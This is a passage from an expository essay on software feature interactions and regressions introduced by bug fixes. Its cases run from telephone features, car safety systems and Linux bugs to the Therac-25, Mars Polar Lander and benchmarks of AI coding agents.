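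An engineer could predict this conflict by reading the two feature descriptions side by side, since both apply to a new call on a busy line. A rule can then settle it, such as having the exchange play the tone first and forward the call only if Ana ignores it.

The other case involves two subscribers. Ana has outgoing call screening, which blocks her calls to a list of numbers that includes Carl's. Ben forwards all his calls to Carl.

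1. Ana dials Ben.
2. Her screening feature looks for Ben's number on the list, does not find it and lets the call through.
3. Ben's forwarding feature redirects the call to Carl.
4. Ana is connected to the person her telephone should never reach.

Neither feature has malfunctioned. Screening works only if a call ends at the number the caller dialled, and forwarding sends the call to a different number. Tests could easily miss the conflict, because it appears only when Ben's forwarding number is on Ana's list.

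Even so, engineers can find it from very short descriptions of the two features. Kolberg and Magill (2002), in *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*, describe each feature by the connection a caller asks for and the one the feature sets up instead:

- Forwarding, which B has: A→B becomes A→C
- Screening, which A has: A→C becomes A→announcement

Forwarding sets up the connection that screening blocks. One of Kolberg and Magill's six rules flags any pair of features that fits this pattern. Another flags two features that belong to the same subscriber and act on the same call, which would cover call waiting and forwarding. The engineer doesn't need to see the code or anyone's list of blocked numbers. To keep the method quick, Kolberg and Magill leave out timing and data, so it produces a list of possible conflicts that someone then has to examine.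 They also developed it on known interactions, although the aim was to find new ones.

Most telephone conflicts are only annoying, but Bredereke's *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions* describes one that could be dangerous. A caller's friend falls ill during a conversation, so the caller puts the friend on hold and calls 911. The caller then needs to ask the friend something, but switching back would put the operator on hold. The emergency feature forbids this, which is sensible for most emergency calls.

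This case is a more dangerous version of one in a benchmark of 22 examples written by people in the telephone industry. Bredereke found that in eight of them, the user could be wrong about what the system was doing. Leveson would call this an error in the user's process model. Comparing the features' specifications would not reveal what a user believes about the features.

### How quickly the checking grows

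A network with *n* features has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three. For 50 features, that makes

- 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs
- 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 triples

If each check took an hour, one engineer working 40 hours a week would need about 31 weeks to check every pair of the 50 features and more than nine years to check every triple. Changing one feature, even to repair it, means rechecking the 49 pairs and 1,176 triples that include it.

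These figures leave out some of the checking, because a pair of features may need to be checked several times with its users in different roles. If a pair involves three users and a recorded announcement, Kolberg and Magill's method checks 24 arrangements. A feature can also interact with another copy of itself, as when two people with call waiting put each other on hold.

### Three approaches and their limits

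Calder and colleagues sort the research into software engineering, formal methods and resolution while the system is running.

Software engineers change how companies develop features. Some design an architecture that allows only safe arrangements of features. Others, such as Kolberg and Magill, filter out combinations that are unlikely to conflict so that people can focus on the rest. Calder and colleagues could not tell how well these methods worked, because few researchers had tried them at industrial scale. Many researchers also accepted that automated tools could only show people where to look for conflicts.

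Formal methods use mathematical descriptions of the features. If feature F₁ has property φ₁ and F₂ has φ₂, a program checks whether the combination still has both. This closely resembles Rushby's requirement of composability. Writing the descriptions also helps by forcing engineers to state their assumptions. But the number of possible states grows so fast that most of these methods check only some of them. A proof about a model is also useful only if the real network behaves like the model.

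This work also revealed a problem for the contracts described earlier. Those contracts work because joining components removes some possible behaviours and adds none. But a new telephone feature nearly always changes the original service, and it can add behaviours. Before forwarding existed, engineers could assume that a call to Ben would never ring Carl's telephone. Once Ben forwards his calls to Carl, that assumption is false, and engineers have to reconsider every feature that depended on it.

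The third approach deals with conflicts during the call. Either a program in the network detects conflicts and chooses a response, or the features negotiate with each other. In principle, this can handle features that nobody has analysed together, which matters when competing companies keep their designs private. But it slows the network down, and the program often lacks the information to choose well. Many such systems respond to a conflict by ending the call. Calder and colleagues think this may be acceptable because losing a single call does little harm, but a car in traffic has no equally harmless option.

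After a decade of research, their pessimistic answer was that "the problem is still unresolved and we have failed thus far". Their overall view was more positive, because researchers understood the problem much better than before and some methods had found unexpected interactions in two contests. However, most experiments had used interactions that people already knew about, and few had tested whether anyone could predict new ones.

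### Interactions that people want

Many feature interactions are useful, so preventing all of them would be a mistake. In one of Zave's examples, two features are more useful together than apart. When a doctor calls a patient from home, one feature displays the doctor's professional number instead of the home number. If the patient calls back later, the other feature finds the doctor wherever he is.

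Zave also points out that whether an interaction is good or bad is often subjective. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, a call for Alice should go on to Carol's telephone. If Alice is borrowing Bob's office while he is away, and Carol is Bob's secretary, the call should stop at Bob's telephone. The settings are identical in both cases, so no program can tell from them alone where the call should go.

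A contract could cover this only if it recorded why each person turned on forwarding. Safety engineers have an easier task in one respect, because nearly everyone agrees that a crash is bad, though they may still disagree about which command a car should obey to avoid one.

### Cars

Car features compete for the same brakes, throttle and steering, but they can also conflict when they use different controls. Juarez Dominguez (2012), in *Detection of Feature Interactions in Automotive Active Safety Features*, gives the example of one feature increasing the throttle while another steers sharply, which could roll the car over. An engineer who checked only for features using the same control would miss this conflict, which comes from the car's motion. That motion is part of the interface between the features even if no specification mentions it.

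In a study at BMW, Vogelsang and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems*, examined the design of the driving and driver-assistance systems for a future sports utility vehicle. They counted a dependency whenever part of one feature sent data to part of another. They found 1,451 dependencies among the 94 features, about one in six of those possible, counting each direction separately. Only nine features were independent of all the others, and one feature influenced 53 others. An earlier study of a truck found that at least 69 per cent of its 55 features had dependencies.

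Vogelsang and Fuhrmann then asked four BMW experts about a sample of dependencies in their own areas. The experts had not known about 58 per cent of them, but usually found a good explanation once they looked at the signals involved. One expert said that if two features were known to work together, nobody documented the dependency. Someone who later changed one of those features would have no warning that the other relied on it.

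A dependency is not necessarily harmful, and four experts are a small sample. A simple program had extracted all 1,451 dependencies from BMW's database in about three seconds, so much of what the experts didn't know was already recorded there. Defenders of part-by-part work can reasonably answer that engineers should use such tools. But the program could not find dependencies that arise through the road or the car's movement, or identify which dependencies were dangerous.

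*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) looked for dangerous interactions in two versions of a self-driving system made by IEE. Each version had four features: cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking for other obstacles. An integration component selected which feature's command to carry out. IEE's engineers had already written priority rules for the conflicts they knew about, and the two versions used different rules.

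Some of these conflicts are easy to settle. If cruise control signals the car to accelerate while a pedestrian is crossing, the car should brake. The conflict is harder to settle when a traffic light turns from orange to red and the car ahead speeds up to get through. Cruise control signals the car to follow, while sign recognition signals it to brake. Braking is right only if the car can stop safely, which depends on its speed, the road, the weather and the car behind.

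The researchers used a program to search for failures in a driving simulator. They counted a failure as an interaction failure only if the whole system broke a safety requirement that the responsible feature met when it ran alone in the same situation. Twelve-hour searches found an average of 5.9 such failures in one version and 7.2 in the other. The researchers also ran a search that only tried to exercise every branch of the integration component. It exercised them all, but found an average of only 0.4 and 1.8 failures.

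The researchers showed IEE's engineers four of the failures, chosen at random. The engineers had not known about any of them and agreed that no single feature was to blame.

These engineers knew the features well and had looked for conflicts, so their experience is evidence against relying on engineers to foresee them. The search found the four failures by running the whole system, but the engineers found ways to prevent all of them by changing only the integration component. A new priority rule might cause other conflicts, so they would need to run the search again after each repair. It is also unclear how well such searches would work on a whole car. *Detecting Feature-Interaction Symptoms in Automotive Software Using Lightweight Analysis* says that modern cars have hundreds of features and doubts that methods based on running the software can handle that many. It proposes searching the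 code instead for patterns that often accompany interactions.

### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

The 19,600 triples matter only if some failures need three features. Researchers at NIST, the American standards agency, have studied how many factors must combine to trigger a software failure. For example, a fault that appears only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300 involves two factors.

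Failures in medical device software were triggered by one to four factors in combination, according to NIST's *Our Research Program*. In thousands of failure reports from various kinds of software, all or nearly all failures needed no more than six. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) conclude in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that if every fault needs at most *n* factors, testing every combination of *n* factors is effectively as good as testing everything.

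This takes far fewer tests than the number of combinations suggests, because each test covers many combinations at once. Take three features that can each be on or off. There are eight ways to set them, but four tests cover every setting of every pair:

| Test | Forwarding | Call waiting | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | On | Off |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | Off | On | On |

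No test has all three features on, so the tests would miss a fault that needs all three. With 50 features, each test covers one setting of each of the 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. The engineer who needed more than nine years was checking the triples one at a time.

This result is encouraging for people who want to divide up the work, since harmful combinations may be small enough to find. But the tests run the features together, so the result does not show that testing components separately would find these combinations. Kuhn and colleagues also limit the result to variables with few possible values and to software that does not depend on complicated sequences of events, whereas a car's speed and distance from other cars vary continuously. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), failures in simulated driving rarely came from one extreme value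 and more often came from subtle combinations, some at long distances and modest speeds.

The failure data are also incomplete. Kuhn and Reilly (2002) note that only 109 of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices came with enough information to count the factors involved. They also describe tests of NASA software that planned a spacecraft's operations, in which testing all individual values and all pairs of values caught 88 per cent of one class of bugs but only 50 per cent of the bugs in one of the software's interfaces.

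### Forty-two bugs in Linux

The kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system has more than ten thousand features that people can include or leave out when they build it. In *42 Variability Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, Abal, Brabrand and Wąsowski studied bugs that appear in some of these configurations but not others. Of the 42 bugs, 30 came from interactions between features, and 12 involved three or more features. No bug involved more than five, which fits the NIST results.

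Most Linux developers work on only one part of the kernel, but 30 of the bugs involved a feature from a different part than the one where the bug appeared. Seventeen bugs produced errors or warnings when the kernel was built in certain configurations. Abal and colleagues infer that the developers who introduced these bugs had built only configurations where the problem did not show.

Turning on as many features as possible would have revealed 20 of the 42 bugs. Many of the others appeared only with a feature off, often because that feature would have set up something another one used. Abal and colleagues therefore suggest testing configurations with exactly one feature off, which would have revealed 40 of the 42. With 50 features, that would take only 50 tests, provided any feature can be turned off without affecting the others. But they devised the strategy after studying these same bugs,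 so it may work less well on new ones. They also warn against drawing statistical conclusions from their sample, which includes only bugs people had already found and fixed.

One of the bugs apparently came from a repair. A driver for a hardware chip would not build in some configurations, so a developer made it depend on another feature. The driver then built, but it also needed data that the kernel set up only when a third feature was on, and it could crash without that data. A later repair removed the added dependency and corrected when the kernel set up the data. Someone who tested the first repair only in the configurations that had failed to build could easily have missed the crash.

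### AI systems that work together

Modular design may make failures easier to anticipate. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares eight autopilots, some built from separate modules and some end-to-end, in which a trained model turns sensor data directly into driving commands. The end-to-end autopilots had many more safety failures than the modular ones in situations that were not among the most critical, so a tester who concentrated on the most critical situations could miss them. The comparison favours modular design, but the eight autopilots may also differ in other ways that affect safety.

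Developers also connect AI agents to one another, much as telephone companies combine features. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system, and that updating one model can change how the whole group behaves. But interaction does not cause every failure in a group, since one of the agents might have failed in the same way alone. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of such groups, lists isolating the effects of interaction as an open problem. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues isolated these effects in cars by running the responsible feature alone in the same situation. Researchers could make a similar comparison with agents, though it may be harder to decide which agent was responsible.

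Some failures come from how people and agents describe the work. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 records of agents working together, which sorted their failures into 14 types. Poor delegation and ambiguous instructions were recurring causes. This supports Wentworth's doubts about ordinary language as an interface, since an agent can follow an instruction exactly and still do something that whoever gave it did not intend.

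## How often bug fixes introduce new bugs

A developer introduced one of the Linux bugs while trying to fix another. When fixes introduce new bugs more often, engineers need to recheck more of the system after each repair. Studies of large programs have found that about 4 to 40 per cent of fixes go wrong, and much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers count.

Some researchers count incorrect fixes, meaning repairs that leave the fault in place, remove only part of it or add a new one. Others count only regressions, in which a change breaks something that worked before.

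### Fixes to four operating systems

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined samples of fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. Between 14.8 and 24.4 per cent of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. These are minimum figures because they exclude bad fixes that no one had noticed. According to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post summarising the study, almost half of the bad fixes could cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security holes.

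Yin and colleagues found that concurrency bugs were the hardest to fix, and that 39 per cent of the fixes for them were incorrect. These bugs occur when a program does several things at once and the result depends on the order in which they happen. Suppose two parts of a banking program sometimes update the same balance at once, and one update is lost. A developer can add a lock so that only one part can use the balance at a time. But both parts may now wait forever if one holds the new lock and needs a second lock, while the other holds the second lock and needs the new one.

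Developers who had never worked on the affected files made 27 per cent of the incorrect fixes. A reader would also need their share of the correct fixes to judge how dangerous unfamiliarity is. The blog post also attributes bad fixes to tight deadlines and to developers concentrating on one bug without checking whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere. Defenders of part-by-part work would say that both are cases of skipped checks.

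The post also quotes a lower estimate from the software researcher Capers Jones, who says that roughly 7 per cent of repairs contain a new defect. Jones puts the figure above 20 per cent for very complex and badly structured programs.

### Changes of one line

An industry expert once claimed that half of all one-line changes to software are wrong. Purushothaman and Perry, in *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, checked this against the history of one subsystem of the 5ESS, a telephone exchange made by Lucent. The subsystem had nearly 2 million lines of code and 72,258 recorded changes to its files. They counted a change as an error if someone later changed the same lines to fix a bug.

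By that measure, fewer than 4 per cent of one-line changes caused an error. The rate was about 2 per cent for adding a line and nearly 5 per cent for modifying one. It rose with the size of the change, to nearly 50 per cent for changes of more than 500 lines. Purushothaman and Perry thought the low rate for one-line changes might be due to Lucent's code inspections, which other companies often skip for such small changes.

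They also reported that nearly 40 per cent of bug fixes introduced at least one more bug, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that 95 per cent of all changes involved fewer than 50 lines. The 40 per cent figure is probably too high, because it appears to come from a chart that covers only lines somebody changed again, which would leave out every fix that nobody had to revisit. On the other hand, their method misses any bugs that a change caused elsewhere in the program.

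### Regression chains in Linux

A fix for one regression can cause a second, and the fix for the second can cause a third. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, looked for such chains among 1,579 regressions reported in 57 versions of Linux. Of the 1,542 changes they identified as having fixed a regression, 60, or about 4 per cent, had also caused one. These changes linked 133 bugs into 100 overlapping chains.

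One chain involved a table that Intel graphics hardware uses to manage memory:

1. A change meant to work around faulty start-up software led to crashes when the driver used table entries that did not exist.
2. The fix restricted the driver to valid entries, but it failed to detect the table's size on another Intel chip.
3. The fix for that chip caused a third bug.
4. A further change fixed the third bug, 290 days after the first report.

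The driver's main developer had written that he wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix".

Bugs in chains, where the fix for one bug introduces the next, took about 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated regressions in the version of Linux where Xiao and colleagues compared the two. It seems more likely that hard bugs led to bad fixes than that bad fixes made the bugs hard, because the first bug was the most difficult in 71 per cent of the chains.

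In 83 of the 100 chains, every bug was in the same kernel subsystem, and about 86 per cent of the bugs were in drivers and other code close to the hardware. Xiao and colleagues point out that developers can hardly test a change on every machine it affects. A fix could work on the developer's own computer and fail on someone else's.

### Why the rates differ

The studies use different denominators. Yin and colleagues give a share of fixes for bugs found after release, while Xiao and colleagues' data give a share of fixes for reported regressions. Jones counts only repairs that add a defect, whereas an incorrect fix may just leave the old one in place. The studies also cover different programs and allow different amounts of time for problems to appear. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) reports that incomplete security fixes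 in Linux went unnoticed for two to seven months, so a researcher who followed each fix for only a month would have missed them.

Tracing a bug to its origin is another source of error. The usual method is called SZZ, after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. It takes the lines that a developer changed to fix a bug, finds the earlier change in the program's history that introduced those lines, and treats that change as the cause of the bug. If the fix only added lines, there is nothing to trace. The method could not work at all on a repair to a trained model, because the repair changes numbers throughout a network, not lines of code.

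Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues investigated 116 bugs by hand in *How Bugs Are Born*, then tested four versions of SZZ against the results. The versions had F-scores between 0.44 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect. The F-score combines the share of flagged changes that did introduce bugs with the share of bug-introducing changes that were flagged.

Some of the bugs did not come from any change to the program's code. For example, the search program ElasticSearch could download add-ons from GitHub. About seven months after developers wrote the relevant lines, GitHub changed its interface and the downloads stopped working. SZZ would trace the bug to the original lines, even though they were correct when written.

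Purushothaman and Perry's whole count relied on the same assumption as SZZ. Xiao and colleagues used SZZ only to fill gaps in the bug reports, and only when a fix was confined to one file, so their 4 per cent is better evidence than the earlier 40 per cent, although it leaves out regressions that nobody reported. Even at 4 per cent, one fix in 25 introduces a new bug, which is too often for engineers to test only the part they repaired.

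### Whether repeated repair comes to an end

Suppose each fix removes one fault but adds *r* new faults on average, and developers eventually find and fix them all. The first fix leaves *r* faults, the fixes for those leave *r*², and so on. The expected number of fixes for one original fault is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

| New faults per fix (r) | Fixes needed for 100 original faults |
|---|---|
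| 0.04 | About 104 |
| 0.2 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | No finite number |

On average, repairs reduce the number of faults in a program only if *r*, the number of new faults introduced per fault removed, is below 1. If *r* is exactly 1, the number of faults stays the same, and if *r* is above 1, the number grows as people make more repairs.

The same incorrect-fix rate can correspond to different values of *r*. Suppose 20 per cent of fixes are incorrect. If all of these leave the old fault in place and add no new ones, *r* is 0, though developers will need 1.25 attempts per fault on average. If each incorrect fix removes the old fault but adds a new one, *r* is 0.2. If each adds five, *r* is 1 and the work never ends. To measure *r*, researchers would have to count all the new faults, including those nobody has reported yet.

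The published rates suggest that repair usually converges, since an *r* of 1 would require bad fixes to add several faults each. However, *r* may rise as a program becomes more tangled. The formula also treats all faults as equal. If a developer corrects ten misspelt labels on a car's display and adds one fault that disables the brakes, *r* is only 0.1, but the car is much less safe.

### The Therac-25

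The Therac-25 treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment, and the machine relied largely on software to check that the equipment matched the treatment. In July 1985 it gave a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, an overdose. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could not reproduce the problem and found nothing wrong with the microswitch it suspected, but changed the microswitch anyway. According to *Major event time line*, an independent consultant recommended a separate device to measure the turntable's position, and in November Canadian regulators asked for more hardware interlocks and for changes to the software.

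AECL had already told hospitals in September that its modifications had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. Leveson and Turner (1993) suspect in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that the company multiplied the switch's failure rate by those of the other interlocks. Such a calculation would leave out the software, which the machine's first safety analysis had also left out.

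In December a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, overdosed a woman, leaving a striped burn on her hip. The hospital staff looked for other explanations and X-rayed her heating pad. Their physicist later wrote that the improvement AECL claimed had kept them from suspecting the machine. AECL told them in February 1986 that no malfunction could have caused the injury.

Two men then received fatal overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. Both times, the operator had typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets. If the operator corrected the entry during that time, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The first man should have received 180 rads, but later simulations indicated that he received 16,500 to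 25,000 rads in less than a second.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator worked out that the fault depended on typing speed, and Hager practised until he could reproduce it. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type. AECL recommended disabling some of the editing keys as a temporary measure, according to the Online Ethics Center.

In January 1987 the Yakima machine gave another patient a fatal overdose because of a different software fault. According to lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, the program added 1 to a counter each time it ran a set-up test, and checked the turntable's position unless the counter was zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with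 the turntable in the wrong position.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was already reviewing AECL's plan to correct the Tyler fault. In February 1987, one of its directors wrote that he was not convinced the software had no other dangerous faults. The agency asked AECL to add hardware to keep the beam off unless the turntable was in the right place. In June, a new safety analysis found four more potentially hazardous subsystems that the fourth version of the plan did not cover. AECL issued the fifth and final version in July, two years after the Hamilton accident.

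The software of an older model, the Therac-20, contained the same typing fault, but separate hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the only symptom was that fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students learned to use the machine.

The microswitch repair may have added no new faults, in which case its *r* was 0. But it left the real faults in place, and AECL's claim about it made hospital staff less likely to suspect the machine.

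### Code written by AI agents

How often AI coding agents break working code depends heavily on whether researchers count by request or over a whole project. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents sequences of 20 requests taken from the histories of 140 open-source projects. The agents had to build on their own earlier code. Hidden tests checked each step, but the agents did not see the results. In 23 to 43 per cent of attempts at a sequence, depending on the agent, at least one change broke something that had worked. If the risk were the same at every step, a chance of only 1.3 to 2.8 per cent per request would produce those figures.

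Older results look worse. In *SWE-CI* (2026), a test of long-term maintenance, most of the 20 models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of their projects, though two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. *TensorBench* (2026) found that 44 to 65 per cent of failed patches had also broken existing tests. It covered only failed patches, so this figure cannot be compared with a share of all patches.

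AI agents may still do less damage per change than people. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) reports potential breaking changes in 3.45 per cent of 23,333 patches by agents and 7.40 per cent of 36,991 patches by people. These figures count changes that might break other code rather than observed breakages, and people may have had harder tasks.

Agents also tend to leave their mistakes unrepaired. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents later repaired only 14 to 33 per cent of the tests that failed, and that a request was about twice as likely to fail if the code it built on was already broken. In that situation *r* is not constant, because each unrepaired fault makes the next change riskier.

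This could happen because agents write code that is hard to build on, even when it works. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents the same task twice, once on top of human developers' changes and once on top of the agent's own. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work. But two-thirds of the agent-built programs were already failing tests from earlier tasks, some of which the agent may never have passed. When the inherited code passed all those tests and the next task still needed doing, the disadvantage disappeared. Cuadron and Gupta likewise found that agents did nearly as well on their own code, once someone had checked it, as on human code.

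In another experiment, Cuadron and Gupta told agents when a request had failed, without saying why, and allowed one attempt at repair. The share of sequences that agents completed rose from 51 to 59 per cent on average, but the repairs also raised the share of sequences with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points. For the two models they tested further, telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of telling it only that the request had failed.

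### What regression tests can catch

A regression test checks that what worked before a change still works afterwards. Developers often add one when they fix a bug, so that the same bug can't return unnoticed. These tests work well for behaviour that someone has thought to check, on the machines where the tests run.

A large program may have too many tests to run after every edit, so it helps to know which ones a change could affect. *TDAD* (2026) gives coding agents a map of the relevant tests. On one task, an agent without the map broke all 322 tests that should have kept passing, while an agent with it broke 12. Each result would count as one bad patch if we counted patches instead of broken tests. The agent with the map also more often declined to produce a patch, which prevents regressions but leaves the original bug.

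Tests are less useful when they are based on the same misunderstanding as the code. In *TensorBench*, 69 per cent of Claude 4.7's failed attempts passed at least 90 per cent of the tests that the model had written itself. Review by another model is not yet a reliable substitute. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, models judging whether finished code was correct were right only 53 per cent of the time.

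Testing can also miss faults that depend on timing. If each press of the Therac-25's "set" button had a 1 in 256 chance of coinciding with the skipped check, a tester who pressed it 100 times would have about a two in three chance of missing the fault. An FDA official, writing about the accidents in 1987, noted that the machines had run for thousands of hours in factories and hospitals without trouble. He thought that testing was unlikely to find every such error, and that designers therefore had to keep the errors that did occur from causing a catastrophe.

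Sometimes the old tests are out of date. If developers deliberately change what a program does, a test of the old behaviour should fail, and someone has to decide whether to correct the program or remove the test. An old test can also pass when the system is dangerous. At the railway crossing, the signal would still turn green forty seconds after the gate opened, as its old test required. To catch the danger, someone would have had to write a new test in which a person kept the gate open for a minute.

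## The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA sent Mars Polar Lander to study the climate near the planet's south pole for 90 days. It reached Mars on 3 December 1999, turned its antenna away from Earth, as planned, to enter the atmosphere, and never sent another signal. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the project for NASA, appointed a board to investigate. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the software probably shut down the engines while the lander was still about 40 metres up.

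The loss of Mars Polar Lander has at least three explanations: a missing line of code, parts that worked individually but not together, and an organisation with too little money. The investigators recorded enough detail to compare them.

### The descent

The lander was to slow down using a heat shield, then a parachute, and finally 12 small engines. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or their thrust could tip the lander over. Each of the three legs therefore had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and a signal from any one leg was enough to stop the engines. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and accepted a touchdown only after two consecutive readings showed contact, which would screen out the briefest stray signals.

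The board's reconstruction runs as follows:

1. About 4 minutes 13 seconds after entry, with the lander still on its parachute, the legs finished unfolding. The movement made the sensors briefly signal a touchdown.
2. At least one false signal lasted for two readings, so the software stored an indication that this leg had touched down. It was not yet allowed to stop the engines.
3. The sensor went back to normal, but the software never cleared the stored indication.
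4. About a minute later, the radar detected a height of 40 metres, and the software began to act on the touchdown data. It first checked for sensors that were stuck on, and would have ignored any it found. The leg's sensor was working normally by then and passed.
5. The software now had a stored touchdown, a sensor marked as good and permission to act, so it shut down the engines.

The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second. With Martian gravity at 3.7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the ground at

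√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

or about 50 miles per hour, roughly nine times the planned landing speed. JPL gives 22 metres per second in some places and about 20 in another, but the lander could not have survived either.

The sources disagree more widely about the height at which the legs unfolded. JPL puts it at about 1,500 metres, while another NASA team's timeline gives 4,800 metres. The higher figure fits better with a further minute of descent, because the lander was still falling at 79 metres per second when it left the parachute. The explanation works with either height.

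How long the false signals lasted matters more. In tests of the legs, they averaged between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could never span two readings, and one of 20 or more always would. Between those limits it depended on timing, so a 15-millisecond signal had about an even chance. If all three legs produced signals of that length, independently timed, the chance that at least one would be accepted was

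1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

or seven in eight. Letting any leg stop the engines protected the lander against a dead sensor, but it also gave a false signal three chances to get through.

For the investigation, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, at temperatures like those on Mars. The signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in one test and 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds in the other. In flight, the signals from either test would have caused an early shutdown.

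### What the investigators could not confirm

No flight data confirm this account. The lander sent none during its descent because the project had decided to spend money only on things that directly helped it land. The board considered 33 ways the mission could have failed and rated seven as plausible, including a steep landing site and a loss of control as fuel shifted between the tanks. Two small probes that travelled with the lander also disappeared. If the lander had failed to separate from the stage that carried all three to Mars, that would explain every loss. The board could not rule this out but thought it unlikely.

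NASA's administrator had also appointed an independent team to review the Mars programme. Its *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) says that nobody can know whether the lander reached the powered part of its descent, but that if it did, the engines almost certainly shut down early. The evidence that the fault existed is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it destroyed this lander. Comparing how engineers missed the fault requires only that the fault existed.

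### The sentence that disappeared

Engineers wrote requirements for the whole landing system, and then a more detailed specification for the software. In simplified wording, the two compare like this:

| System requirement | Software requirement |
|---|---|
| Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before entry to keep the processor's load constant | Read the sensors 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing, whether or not the software may yet declare a landing |
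| Do not use the data until 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40) | – |
| Test each sensor with two consecutive readings before using its data, and ignore any that seems to have failed | When landing detection is switched on, mark a sensor as bad if it shows touchdown on two consecutive readings |
| Base the decision that the lander has touched down on two consecutive readings from one sensor | Declare a landing after two consecutive touchdown readings from any good sensor |

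The rule about when to start using the data never reached the software specification. JPL thinks this may be why the programmers saw no need to clear the stored indication at 40 metres. The tests did not cover the rule either, because testers checked the software against its written requirements.

Copying the sentence across might not have been enough. It was meant to guard against failed sensors and false signals, but it mentioned neither. A programmer could have stored a reading early, acted on it at 40 metres, and believed that the software had not "used" the data before then. A requirement saying that the sensors give false signals when the legs unfold would have been much harder to misread.

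The engineers had the software begin reading the sensors about 12 minutes before it needed them, because sudden changes in the processor's load had caused problems on other missions. Nothing in the investigation suggests that this precaution failed to keep the load steady. But it also meant that the software was reading the sensors when the legs unfolded.

### How the tests missed it

The mechanical engineers had evidence of the false signals well before launch, from a test of the legs on 16 June 1997. Two weeks later, a group reviewed the touchdown code without considering the false signals. The engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about them, was not at the meeting.

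The best chance to find the fault came on 4 June 1998, when engineers unfolded the legs on the spacecraft itself with the touchdown software running. The sensors had been miswired because of a mistake in a wiring drawing, so the software received no usable signal from them. Technicians then pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing, but the software did not register it. Once the wiring was corrected, they pushed again and the software detected a touchdown.

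The team did not repeat the leg-unfolding test after correcting the wiring. The second push showed that the new wiring worked, but the leg test had been run with the old wiring, so its result was invalid. JPL says that repeating the test might have exposed the software fault. Engineers who correct a fault partway through testing need to check that the correction works and find out which earlier results depended on the faulty part.

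Another test was falsely reassuring. Engineers simulated a sensor that was stuck on, and the software correctly ignored it and landed using the others. They did not simulate a sensor that came on briefly and then went off.

NASA had one more opportunity to catch the error in the autumn of 1999, after it lost the lander's companion spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter. JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts, who drew up a fault tree for the landing and correctly identified a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure. Lockheed Martin Astronautics, which built the lander, described how it had designed and tested the software. The experts accepted this account, which turned out to be wrong.

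A test of the 2001 lander finally revealed the fault by accident. An engineer pressed the touchdown simulation button too early and released it on realising the mistake. Later in the test, the engines shut down before landing.

### A missing line of code

A column in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, notes that the review isolated the failure to one routine. The fix for the 2001 lander was a single line of code that reset the stored indication to "false" each time the software read the sensor. If the latest two readings both showed a touchdown, the next step would set it to "true" again, so the engines would still stop on a real landing.

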